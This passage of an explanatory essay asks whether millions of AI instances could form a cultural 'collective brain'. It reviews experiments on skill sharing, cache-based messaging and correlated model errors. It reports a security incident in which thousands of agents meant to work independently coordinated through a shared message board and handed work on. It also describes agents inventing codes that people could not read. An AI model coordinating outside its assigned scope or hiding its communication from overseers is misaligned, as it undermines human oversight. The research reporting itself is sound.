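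Training on model output can also go wrong much faster. In one of the 16 set-ups that O'Neill and colleagues compared, a student training on its own answers collapsed into repetitive output. This did not happen in similar set-ups, so the failure is possible but not necessarily common.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model may also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pass on a liking for an animal through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any continuation that contains anything else and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student about its favorite animal, it sometimes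 answers that it loves cats.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers with its usual opening instructions, but in only 13 percent without them. Before training, it named the wolf in 9 percent.

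In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. It could also pass between models with different starting weights, training data or designs, but usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

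It is unclear how well developers could remove such a signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, students still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in one model family, but only 5 to 36 percent in another.

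These experiments show that checking the visible content of training data isn't enough to know what a student model will learn from it. They mostly concern harmless preferences, so they don't show how easily more complicated behavior would spread.

### Notes, shared files and skill libraries

AI instances can pass on what they have learned without retraining by writing it down. One instance saves a note, a piece of code or a set of instructions, and other instances later read it into their contexts. A skill file is a self-contained procedure that an agent can load when needed. *SkillClaw* (2026) uses evidence from a group of deployed agents to improve shared skills.

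Text can be copied exactly, but whoever writes it has to decide what to include, and summaries can lose a lot. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which a system lost 60 percent of the facts when it condensed a long context to make room.

One system turns each finished task into a short rule about what to do in a particular situation. Its developers tested it on 97 simulated banking requests, with four attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in about 25 percent of attempts without the rules, and in 40 percent with them when it was given the correct solution after each failure. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points when it used Mistral's.

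Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the system. The agents faced the same requests each time, so the results are better evidence that agents can reuse a recorded solution than that they can apply it to new problems.

The source of a skill file makes a large difference. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) gave an agent called Hermes skill files from several sources and tested it on 75 tasks:

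| Source of the skill files | Hermes's score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Codex | 37.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% |
| People | 48.0% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 51.9% |

An agent may benefit more from another agent's notes than from its own. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robotics test in which a model scored 46.9 percent with no library of skills, 42.4 percent with its own library and 60.6 percent with another model's. Instructions that suit a strong agent may not suit a weak one, so *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes a way to rewrite them by comparing how the two agents perform on the same tasks.

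*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tested agents on websites that change over time and found that the number of files in an agent's library didn't explain how well it coped with the changes.

### Messages and internal states

Running agents can also send one another messages. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) says that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate only in natural language. Any model can read text, and so can the people supervising it. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found in *GLOSSOGEN* that when agents invent a language, newcomers can learn it just by observing its use. But a message contains only what the sender puts into words, and the receiver loses the message when its context ends.

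Researchers are experimenting with sending the results of a model's internal calculations instead of text. As a model processes text, each of its layers calculates numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) and stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how a system can join one agent's cache to another's, layer by layer. The receiving agent then continues as though it had already processed the sender's text.

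According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of the same model can use one another's caches directly, while different models generally need a translator. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) tries to avoid translation by pairing models whose caches have the same shape. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a translator between models and reports about 3 to 5 percent better accuracy than exchanging text, at 2.5 times the speed. The amount of training grows quickly if each pair needs its own translators, since ten different models would need 90 to cover every direction.

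Caches are also large. The dimensions that *Think Before You Speak* gives for Qwen3-8B imply 73,728 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 147 megabytes, while the text takes up about four kilobytes.

When an instance sends its complete cache to an identical copy, the copy receives nothing it couldn't calculate by reading the sender's complete context. Sending the cache saves reading time and avoids the loss of information in a summary. But it doesn't change the receiver's weights, so it is no more permanent than a message.

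### One debugging trick and a million instances

Suppose an instance is repairing a program whose tests fail at random. After many attempts, it finds that two tests write to the same temporary file and giving each test its own folder solves the problem. It can explain this in 200 tokens.

If an AI instance that has learned a trick explains it to ten others, and each of them passes the explanation on to ten more, the sixth round of messages reaches a million instances. Rewording the explanation may introduce errors. If each message had a 5 percent chance of losing an essential detail, about 74 percent of that last million would receive a sound version. Forwarding the original text would avoid these errors. In both cases, each instance loses the trick when its context ends.

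If the instance saves the explanation in a shared file, all the others can read the original wording within moments, and so can instances that start next month. A mistaken explanation would spread just as easily. The other instances still have to look for the file. If a million needed it, 80 percent of them found it, and 70 percent of those applied it correctly, 560,000 would solve the problem. A million readings would use 200 million tokens.

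To put the trick into the weights, a developer would have to collect the record of the repair, turn it into varied training examples, train the model and check that it hadn't lost other skills. A million new instances could then start with the trick without using tokens to read about it. Instances still running on the old weights would not gain the trick. If later training made the model lose the trick, every new copy would lack it, because they would all have the same weights.

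A shared file comes closest to Hinton's picture of 10,000 people who immediately know what one of them has learned, but only the instances that open the file benefit. Averaging weights could give every copy what one instance has learned without each copy having to look for it, but only after someone had trained on it and replaced the weights in use.

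## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can control a group of AI agents more closely than a group of people. (An agent here is an AI instance that can act, for example by saving a file or sending a message.) Researchers can set the number of agents, who can contact whom and what each one remembers, and they can restart the same group as often as they like.

A group of agents can outperform a single agent just because it makes more attempts. Suppose an agent solves a problem 10 percent of the time. If ten agents work on it separately, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Ten agents that exchange messages and succeed 60 percent of the time would therefore do slightly worse than ten that never communicate, even though they succeed six times as often as one agent. Best-of-N means running N separate attempts and keeping the best. The best of many attempts beats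 the average one, as in Henrich's equation, but no agent has to learn from another.

A fair comparison gives a group of agents and its baseline the same total compute, which researchers often count in tokens. The baseline can be the same number of isolated agents, or one agent with the whole group's budget. The theory also predicts that a group will keep improving as new members replace old ones, so experiments need to test whether gains continue over generations. Because every agent starts with a great deal of human knowledge from its training, experimenters also have to check whether a group has discovered something or only recalled it.

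### Agents that inherit earlier work

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents search a grid for food and die when they run out of energy or reach a fixed age. They can leave pieces of text, called artefacts, for later agents to read, edit or destroy. One agent left path markers that others used to find their way and gather food. In another case, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that drew on separate maps of food.

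This resembles cumulative culture, but a second language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, inferred which artefacts descended from which. A later plan might resemble an earlier one only because similar models tend to write similar things. Protocols and manifestos must also have been common in the models' training data. A master plan is more elaborate than a note, but it is better technology only if agents with it find more food or live longer than agents without it.

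Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, studied how long a tradition can last when its records decay. They ran groups of three agents, drawn from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for 100 cycles. The agents began each cycle with no memory and could use only a shared text store and their messages. A program gradually scrambled old text and deleted it after about 16 cycles. The agents' instructions were little more than to explore and play.

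In each of the ten runs, the agents wrote about as much text as a novel contains, and themes recurred in a structured way for longer than any piece of text survived. Some invented names lasted nearly all 100 cycles, so the agents must have rewritten them at least five times. This is good evidence that agents with no memory can keep a tradition going, with each cycle serving as a generation, but it doesn't show that they improved anything. By the study's measures, the text returned to the same sequences of themes more than human books do.

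Jones and Hauert also asked the models to write at similar length in a single context, but the models either refused or fell into repetitive loops. The comparison wasn't equal, because they didn't give a single agent the same store and 300 turns. Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they didn't vary the rate of decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the agents to organise their records.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took more care to rule out knowledge from training. In their GlossoGen experiments, one agent could see and treat the symptoms of a cube-shaped alien, while another had the treatment manual. They invented the alien because models given a human patient had relied on what they knew about medicine. Each character in a message used a second of the available time. Pairs running on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 kept using English when they had 2,000 characters per round. With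 only 150, they often developed a code that people couldn't understand, provided they could discuss it between rounds. Pairs running on two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, never did.

The researchers then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. The newcomer saw earlier messages and the actions that followed, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers learned the code anyway, partly by asking about terms whose meaning they couldn't work out from their parts. Even models that had failed to invent a code could learn one. Experienced pairs could understand new combinations that followed the code's rules, so they had done more than memorise a list of phrases.

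This is strong evidence that an agent can inherit something that it could not have invented and that was not in its training data. However, a stronger agent and its partner could invent such a code within 15 rounds, so some members of a mixed group could have invented one themselves. The experiment also can't show that a group has an advantage over a single agent, because one agent with both the symptoms and the manual would have needed no code.

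SwarmWorld comes closer to measuring technology. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of research by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, hundreds of initially identical agents built devices and wrote programs to control them. The agents specialised as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. The researchers then removed the agents and tested the devices in a simulator, under disturbances the agents had not seen. Most reuse began when an agent came across a device, not when another agent told it about one.

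Agents that shared a world developed a wider and more resilient range of technology than a best-of-N search by isolated agents. But the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device, which suggests that making many attempts was nearly enough for that. The wider range is better evidence for a collective brain, though it would be more convincing with a count of tokens. Best-of-N normally equalises the number of agents, and agents that study one another's devices may use more compute.

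### What changes as groups grow

Adding agents can change what a group does without making it more capable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five turns. Nobody rewards the whole group for agreeing, but nearly every group ends up using a single word.

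To study large groups with less computation, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. They then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they started with almost no preference, but groups tended to settle on "African". The last column below gives the chance that two separate groups of the same size would settle on different words.

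| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" | Chance that two groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 72% | 40% |
| 100 | 98% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | About 0% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse a preference. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

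These results weaken the case for dividing a population to preserve variety. In the resin and cord example, separate groups were useful because each was equally likely to choose either method. If large groups of identical agents all have the same hidden leaning, separating them adds little variety. Mixing models might work better, since groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" where groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". But neither word was better in this game. With a real technique, agents would also learn from whether it worked, which could strengthen or overcome the leaning.

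Larger groups may also find it harder to cooperate. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write their strategies as programs, which made it practical to simulate hundreds of agents. When they modelled users choosing between agents, the populations were at significant risk of settling into outcomes that were bad for everyone, particularly when they were large and cooperation brought relatively little benefit. Searching for new techniques could pose a similar dilemma, because an agent that only copies others avoids the work of searching.

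Adding more agents doesn't necessarily give each one more contacts. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes 50 agents with memories and distinct personas that could freely contact one another on three social platforms. In every run, they began by communicating widely and ended up with a small set of lasting pairs. Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, so estimating their connectedness from their number would greatly exaggerate it, as it can for foragers.

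### Choosing what to share

*Collective innovation in groups of large language models* (Nisioti and others, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Colas and colleagues group it with other studies that followed the Montpellier design, in which separate pairs visit one another. They say these studies generally found occasional contact better than constant sharing.

Colas and colleagues' search for better sharing rules suggests that such rules help more in larger groups. They developed the rules for ten simulated players, then tried them on other groups. Groups of six made 17 percent more discoveries with these rules than with standard arrangements, and groups of 20 made 49 percent more. A likely reason is that a player could take in only 20 recipes per turn. A larger group has more recipes to choose from, so it matters more which ones reach a player. When Gemini 3 Flash controlled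 the players, the gain was 16 percent.

Sharing helped little without good rules. Groups that shared randomly chosen recipes found 67 items on average, about as many as groups that shared nothing, compared with 88 under the best rules. The comparison is fair because every group had the same number of turns. Finding the rules took a lot of computation, though. In each search, the researchers tested up to 200 candidates and played 30 games with each, for a total of up to nine million turns. That could be worthwhile if people can reuse the rules, and the rules did transfer to altered versions of the game.

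The standard arrangements did not include a single player with all 1,500 of a group's turns. Such a player would never repeat another player's failed combination. The game also has a fixed list of items and comes from a public website, so a language model may have seen some of the recipes in training.

### Groups and isolated learners at equal cost

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) compares agents that could observe one another with the same number of isolated agents. It counts every token the agents used, including those used to decide whom to copy.

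In the first experiment, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before each choice, an agent could look at what another had chosen and earned. A simple algorithm, with no language model, earned more when it could observe others, so the information was useful. Language models did not reliably benefit. Compared with isolated agents over 100 rounds, agents that could observe others earned 1.5 percent more with Qwen3-14B, 4 percent more with Ministral-3-14B and 21 percent less with GPT-OSS-20B. At equal cost, none of the three differences was statistically reliable.

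The agents copied good options. With GPT-OSS, a copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself in 93 percent of the cases that the researchers could compare. But agents then stopped looking for other options, much as the fully connected students in Montpellier abandoned one of the two paths. Qwen agents instead used so many tokens deciding whether to observe that they completed a choice in only 81 percent of rounds, compared with 98 percent for isolated agents. Reserving tokens for choosing, or making agents explore on their own in some rounds, fixed these problems, but the researchers still found no reliable advantage from contact.

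The second experiment allowed knowledge to accumulate. Groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files for following complicated instructions, and could copy one another's files. The researchers tested the files on 200 new questions. In one condition, the model decided when to copy and from whom. In two others, a simple rule decided, either at random or by favouring sources that had done well. The table shows the difference in accuracy between sharing and isolated agents at equal cost, in percentage points with standard errors. (The isolated agents in the last two rows also used an algorithm to decide which files to revise and use.)

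| Who decides when and whom to copy | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The model | +0.1 ± 0.4 | +1.0 ± 0.9 |
| A random rule | +0.6 ± 0.9 | +1.6 ± 0.4 |
| A rule favouring successful sources | +0.8 ± 0.8 | +3.3 ± 1.8 |

Only one of the six comparisons, the random rule with GLM, showed a clear advantage, which is modest evidence. The other five don't rule out a useful effect. For example, with six groups per condition, the 95 percent range for GLM agents that made their own decisions runs from about 1 point worse to 3 points better.

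Agents built on one another's work. By the end, with both models, more than half of the files in use had passed from one agent to another and been revised further. But copying reduced variety. When five GPT-OSS agents shared files, all the files in use typically descended from a single early revision, while five isolated agents kept nearly five separate lines. A sharing group therefore soon depended on whether that one revision had started in a good direction, while an isolated group had about five independent chances.

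The timing of contact mattered too. When each GLM agent could make exactly four observations, agents that spread them over the whole experiment finished 2.4 points ahead of those that used them all in the first ten rounds. They also finished 3 points ahead of isolated agents, though this compares final accuracy, not accuracy at equal cost. Agents that waited were more likely to find files that others had already improved. This agrees with the human experiment in which early visits led some pairs to abandon their own path.

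Jha and colleagues used fairly small or inexpensive models and kept the group size fixed within each experiment, so their results don't show whether the strongest models would choose better or what happens as groups grow. In the alien experiment, only stronger models could invent a code, so stronger models may also be better at learning from others.

### Which studies meet the tests

No study here clearly meets all three tests. The table omits the studies of naming, cooperation and free contact because they didn't measure whether groups improved at a task.

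| Study | Better at equal cost? | Gains over generations? | New to the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TerraLingua* | No set task to compare | Texts became more elaborate | Familiar kinds of text |
| Jones and Hauert | No equal comparison | Themes lasted, but no measured improvement | New names and stories |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Task required two agents | Newcomers learned the code | Yes |
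| SwarmWorld, as summarised by Envisioning | Wider range of devices, but token costs unclear | Technology accumulated, with benefits that depended on the timescale | Devices faced unseen disturbances |
| Colas and colleagues | Yes, for the same number of turns | Same players throughout | No, a fixed list of items |
| Jha and colleagues | Clearly only with one simple rule | Same agents throughout | Better instructions for a familiar kind of task |

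Even the comparison by Jha and colleagues omits a strong baseline, a single agent given as many tokens as the whole group. Their isolated GPT-OSS-120B agents used roughly 52 million tokens per group of five while learning. One agent with that many tokens could work through about 245 rounds instead of 49, and each revision could draw on everything it had tried before. Five agents might still do better if they explored approaches that one agent would neglect. They could also finish in about a fifth of the time, which may matter more than token use when a problem is urgent.

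## Whether millions of AI instances would form a collective brain

Most of these experiments used small groups, but a developer with enough computers could run millions of instances. According to the theory, they would form a collective brain only if they also had varied ideas, links through which to learn from one another, faithful transmission and a way to tell better ideas from worse ones. AI has a clear advantage over people in transmission, and developers can add instances and links fairly easily, but it is harder to get varied ideas and select the better ones.

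### Populations that already exist

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents at a time were running on one of its internal platforms. This figure doesn't measure how connected the agents were. If each agent works on its own task and nobody saves what it learns, each is effectively a separate population of one.

A security incident at OpenAI provides better evidence of contact. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident, in which agents coordinated through a shared message board. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per agent. One agent that was running out of computing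 budget handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others.

Agents can therefore form links, pass on knowledge and divide up work without a developer arranging it. But most of the agents running then never joined the exchange, so the effective population was far smaller than the total number of agents. The number of messages also doesn't show how much the agents learned from them.

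Anthropic published a more direct test of research ability in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem and shared their findings on a forum. They closed 97 percent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people working 40 hours each, and used about $18,000 of computing. This is encouraging evidence of what a group of agents can do, although it comes from the company that makes them. The test didn't include nine isolated agents for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the forum helped.

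### Exact copies in Henrich's equation

Henrich notes that perfect replication would make both α, the typical copying loss, and β, the spread of results, equal to zero. Computers can copy files and weights perfectly, so AI comes close to this case. Henrich was writing about human learners, and what follows is a new calculation from his equation, not a published result. With both quantities at zero, the change in average skill is

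Δz̄ = −0 + 0 × (0.577 + ln N) = 0

for a population of any size. No minimum number of learners is needed to keep the skill, because a single stored copy is enough. But more learners also add nothing. A million instances that only copy one another will never improve on what they started with.

Real instances vary when they try something new, so a more realistic version of the model separates copying from experimenting. Suppose the instances save the best solution so far, all try to improve it, and replace it only with a better one. Suppose also that their attempts are as unreliable as those of people learning a hard skill, with an α/β ratio of 8.5. The table compares these instances with Henrich's human learners.

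| Learners or instances | Change per round, people copying imperfectly | Change per round, best version kept on file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.92β | +0.0002β |
| 1,000 | −1.02β | +0.19β |
| 4,000 | +0.37β | +0.67β |
| 1,000,000 | +5.89β | +5.89β |

A thousand people would lose this skill, while a thousand instances would slowly improve it. Exact copying therefore protects small groups from the Tasmanian effect but does little to speed up very large ones, where somebody beats the old standard in nearly every round anyway. People also keep records of designs, though a drawing of a kayak doesn't preserve everything its maker knew.

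The right-hand column holds only if the attempts are independent, because a million instances that all try the same change count as only one attempt.

### How alike AI systems are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the answers were using a program that represents meaning as a list of numbers. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

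That comparison exaggerates the sameness, because any two answers to one request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some sameness remains.

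When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. The original study had no human answers to compare with, so it can't show that people would have been more original.

Similarity between models matters more when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed, so better models may bring less variety.

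But some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models in their sample of 38 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how similarly the models write by compressing pairs of texts together, since texts that share patterns compress to a smaller size. Agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Differences in the meaning of their answers showed no such pattern. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that developers should choose models for how differently they work rather than for how many companies made them.

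Correlated forecasting errors are another often-quoted kind of evidence, but a much weaker one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He concluded that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. But he calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Because all three models faced the same outcomes, their errors could correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. If two forecasters give unrelated probabilities that vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86.

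In the mathematics results of *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026), all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen estimated the underlying correlation between models at 0.78, which would predict that they all fail together on only about 2.1 percent of problems. The models therefore seem to share weaknesses that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. However, 17 problems is a small number, and the test's answer key may be wrong for some of them. If the failures are real, no method of choosing among these models' answers could solve those problems.

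### How much correlation costs

A second new calculation shows what such correlations would do to a search by a million instances. Suppose the quality of their attempts follows a normal distribution and every pair of attempts has the same correlation, ρ. Each attempt then has a part that all the instances share and a part of its own. Only the second part can make one attempt better than another, so on average the best attempt beats the mean by

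√(1 − ρ) × m(N)

standard deviations, where m(N) is the expected advantage of the best of N independent attempts. For a million attempts, m(N) is about 4.86. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the advantage to 1.54, which is what one would expect from the best of ten independent attempts.

Correlation reduces the benefit of averaging a million opinions even more. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent opinions N correlated ones are worth, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

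| Correlation between instances | Independent attempts with an equally good best result | Independent opinions with an equally good average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | About 300,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | About 2,000 | 2 |
| 0.78 | About 55 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors that everyone shares. A search, however, needs only one exceptional attempt, and a million instances still produce some exceptional ones even if most of their attempts are the same.

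Fortuna and Bertalanič found this difference in practice. They had teams of up to 30 instances of small open models make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A single instance came within a factor of ten of the right answer 31.6 percent of the time. Averaging 30 estimates raised this only to 33.4 percent, although at least one of the 30 was that close 57.3 percent of the time. On school mathematics, discussion raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 with 29. The instances had to answer before explaining themselves, so much of that gain probably came from a second chance to think rather than from their teammates.

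The table is partly unfair to AI because it compares instances with perfectly independent thinkers, and people also share textbooks, teachers and fashions. Nobody has measured how strongly human researchers' attempts at a hard problem correlate, so we can't use the table to work out how many people a million instances are equivalent to.

Correlation between instances matters mainly when they work on the same problem. If each instance has a different problem, thinking alike does no harm, except that they may all fail at the same kinds of step. Developers can add variety to a shared search by giving instances different data, tools or instructions, or by using different models. The naming game of Flint and colleagues suggests that dividing identical copies into separate groups may not be enough.

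### Recognising the best attempt

Even a varied search is useless if nobody can pick out the best result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The gap shows that a group can produce a correct answer without choosing it, though it doesn't mean that the models knew nearly all the answers. If the questions had four options each, 15 random guessers would include the right one 98.7 percent of the time.

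Using another AI model as the judge is only a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated weaker models, because they marked shared errors as correct, and underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own were wrong. Such a judge would therefore underrate the exceptional instance on which Henrich's process depends.

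Good ideas are easier to pick out when checks are quick and reliable. An instance that writes a faster program can run tests to show within seconds that it works and is faster. Checking a new drug or a theory of history may take years. Checks also need to be more accurate when a smaller share of the ideas is good. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and a check accepts every good idea but also 1 percent of the bad ones. Out of a million ideas, it would pass about 100 good ones and 10,000 bad ones. Running ten times as many instances would produce ten times as many of both, and someone would still have to sort them.

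### The case that AI would surpass human society

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a form of superintelligence made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. No member would need to be a genius. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of AI instances work at 10 to 100 times human speed, independently or together. A million instances working 50 times as fast as people would do as much work in a year as 50 million people.

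The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on copying. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, he argues that people underestimate AI because they focus on how clever one model will be and overlook what digital minds can do collectively. An AI firm could run as many copies of an outstanding engineer as it could pay for, put some in every department and combine what they learned, whereas a human firm has only the original, who will eventually retire.

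The collective brain theory gives this argument some support. Human experts take decades to train and can teach only a few people closely. Specialisation also leaves each human craft with fewer learners, which makes its hardest skills easier to lose. AI instances would not face this trade-off, because one stored copy can preserve a craft that nobody is practising. They could divide knowledge into far more specialities than people can and connect any two specialists within seconds.

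Copying a model does not automatically make its instances coordinate better, however. Instances with the same weights may understand one another easily, but they still need to keep track of which instance has found what. In the controlled studies of AI agents, sharing often brought little benefit when agents had the same total resources. Engineers may well find ways to make sharing worthwhile. If they do, the advantages in speed and copying are large enough that a population of capable models could outdo human researchers wherever it can check its own work quickly.

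### The case that it would not

Faster thinking speeds up research less when experiments take a long time. If a project needs three years of thinking and one year of experiments, and AI does the thinking 50 times as fast, the project still takes almost 13 months. Even faster AI would save less than one more month. Amodei accepts this limit, and also lists scarce data and human constraints among the limits on his imagined country. He still expects very rapid progress, because instances can run many experiments at the same time and design better ones.

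Experiments are also a source of the variety that AI populations lack. Instances that read the same papers will tend to produce the same ideas, but one that gets an unexpected result in a laboratory has information the others lack. Slow access to the physical world would limit how quickly AI instances could test ideas and how different their ideas would be. A population confined to data centers might exhaust the obvious combinations of what people have already written and then improve much more slowly.

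AI populations also depend on human institutions. People wrote most of what the models learned from, and they run the hospitals, factories and power stations that AI would need. A regulator can take months to approve a drug trial however quickly someone designed it. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon replace human society as a whole, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could make most new discoveries, because laboratories already make discoveries while relying on others for electricity.

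These objections are stronger in some fields than in others. Mathematics and software need few physical experiments, and their results are easy to check. The main obstacle there is the similarity of the instances, and a search can overcome much of that by making a very large number of attempts. Medicine, farming and government face all the obstacles. A population of AI instances could be far ahead of people in some kinds of knowledge and still rely on them for others.

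### AI as part of the human collective brain

At present, AI and human society learn from each other, which comparing them as rivals leaves out. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann and others, 2023), which Henrich co-wrote, argues that intelligent machines are changing how human culture varies, spreads and is selected. On this view, chatbots are a new kind of demonstrator. Someone who could once learn only from neighbours can now ask a model trained on the writing of millions of strangers. If the answers are good, this enormously increases the effective population that person learns from.

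If everyone consults the same demonstrator, though, human variety may shrink. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues explored this worry with Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026). They assumed that using AI for suggestions reduces people's copying losses by 20 percent and the spread in their results by 5 percent, and that letting AI do most of the work halves both.

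By Henrich's equation, if 4,000 people learn a fairly easy skill, with a ratio of 6, their average skill rises by 2.87β per generation without AI. Under these assumptions, it rises by 3.63β with AI suggestions but only 1.44β when AI does most of the work (all three figures use the original β). In the last case, α and β are both halved, which leaves the critical population size unchanged but slows both the improvement of skills and the decline of those too hard for the population. AI suggestions lower the critical size from 227 to about 88.

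In the simulation, groups that relied heavily on AI were ahead at first, but those that used it for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations. This ranking depends on percentages that Zhong and colleagues chose rather than measured. If heavy use reduced losses by much more than it reduced variety, the groups that relied heavily on AI could finish ahead.

There is little direct evidence yet that AI has narrowed the range of what people think. Spiro tracked 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. People's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. After he allowed for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. However, his study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and Metaculus forecasters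 are unusually skilled and may be less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

Zhong and colleagues also identify a conflict between individual and group interests that better evidence might not resolve. In their simulation, people who let AI do most of the work get better results than their neighbours, so others copy the habit, even though the whole group would eventually do better without it. More careful use could prevail only where groups had little contact with each other, because those that had preserved their variety could then pull ahead before the habit reached them.
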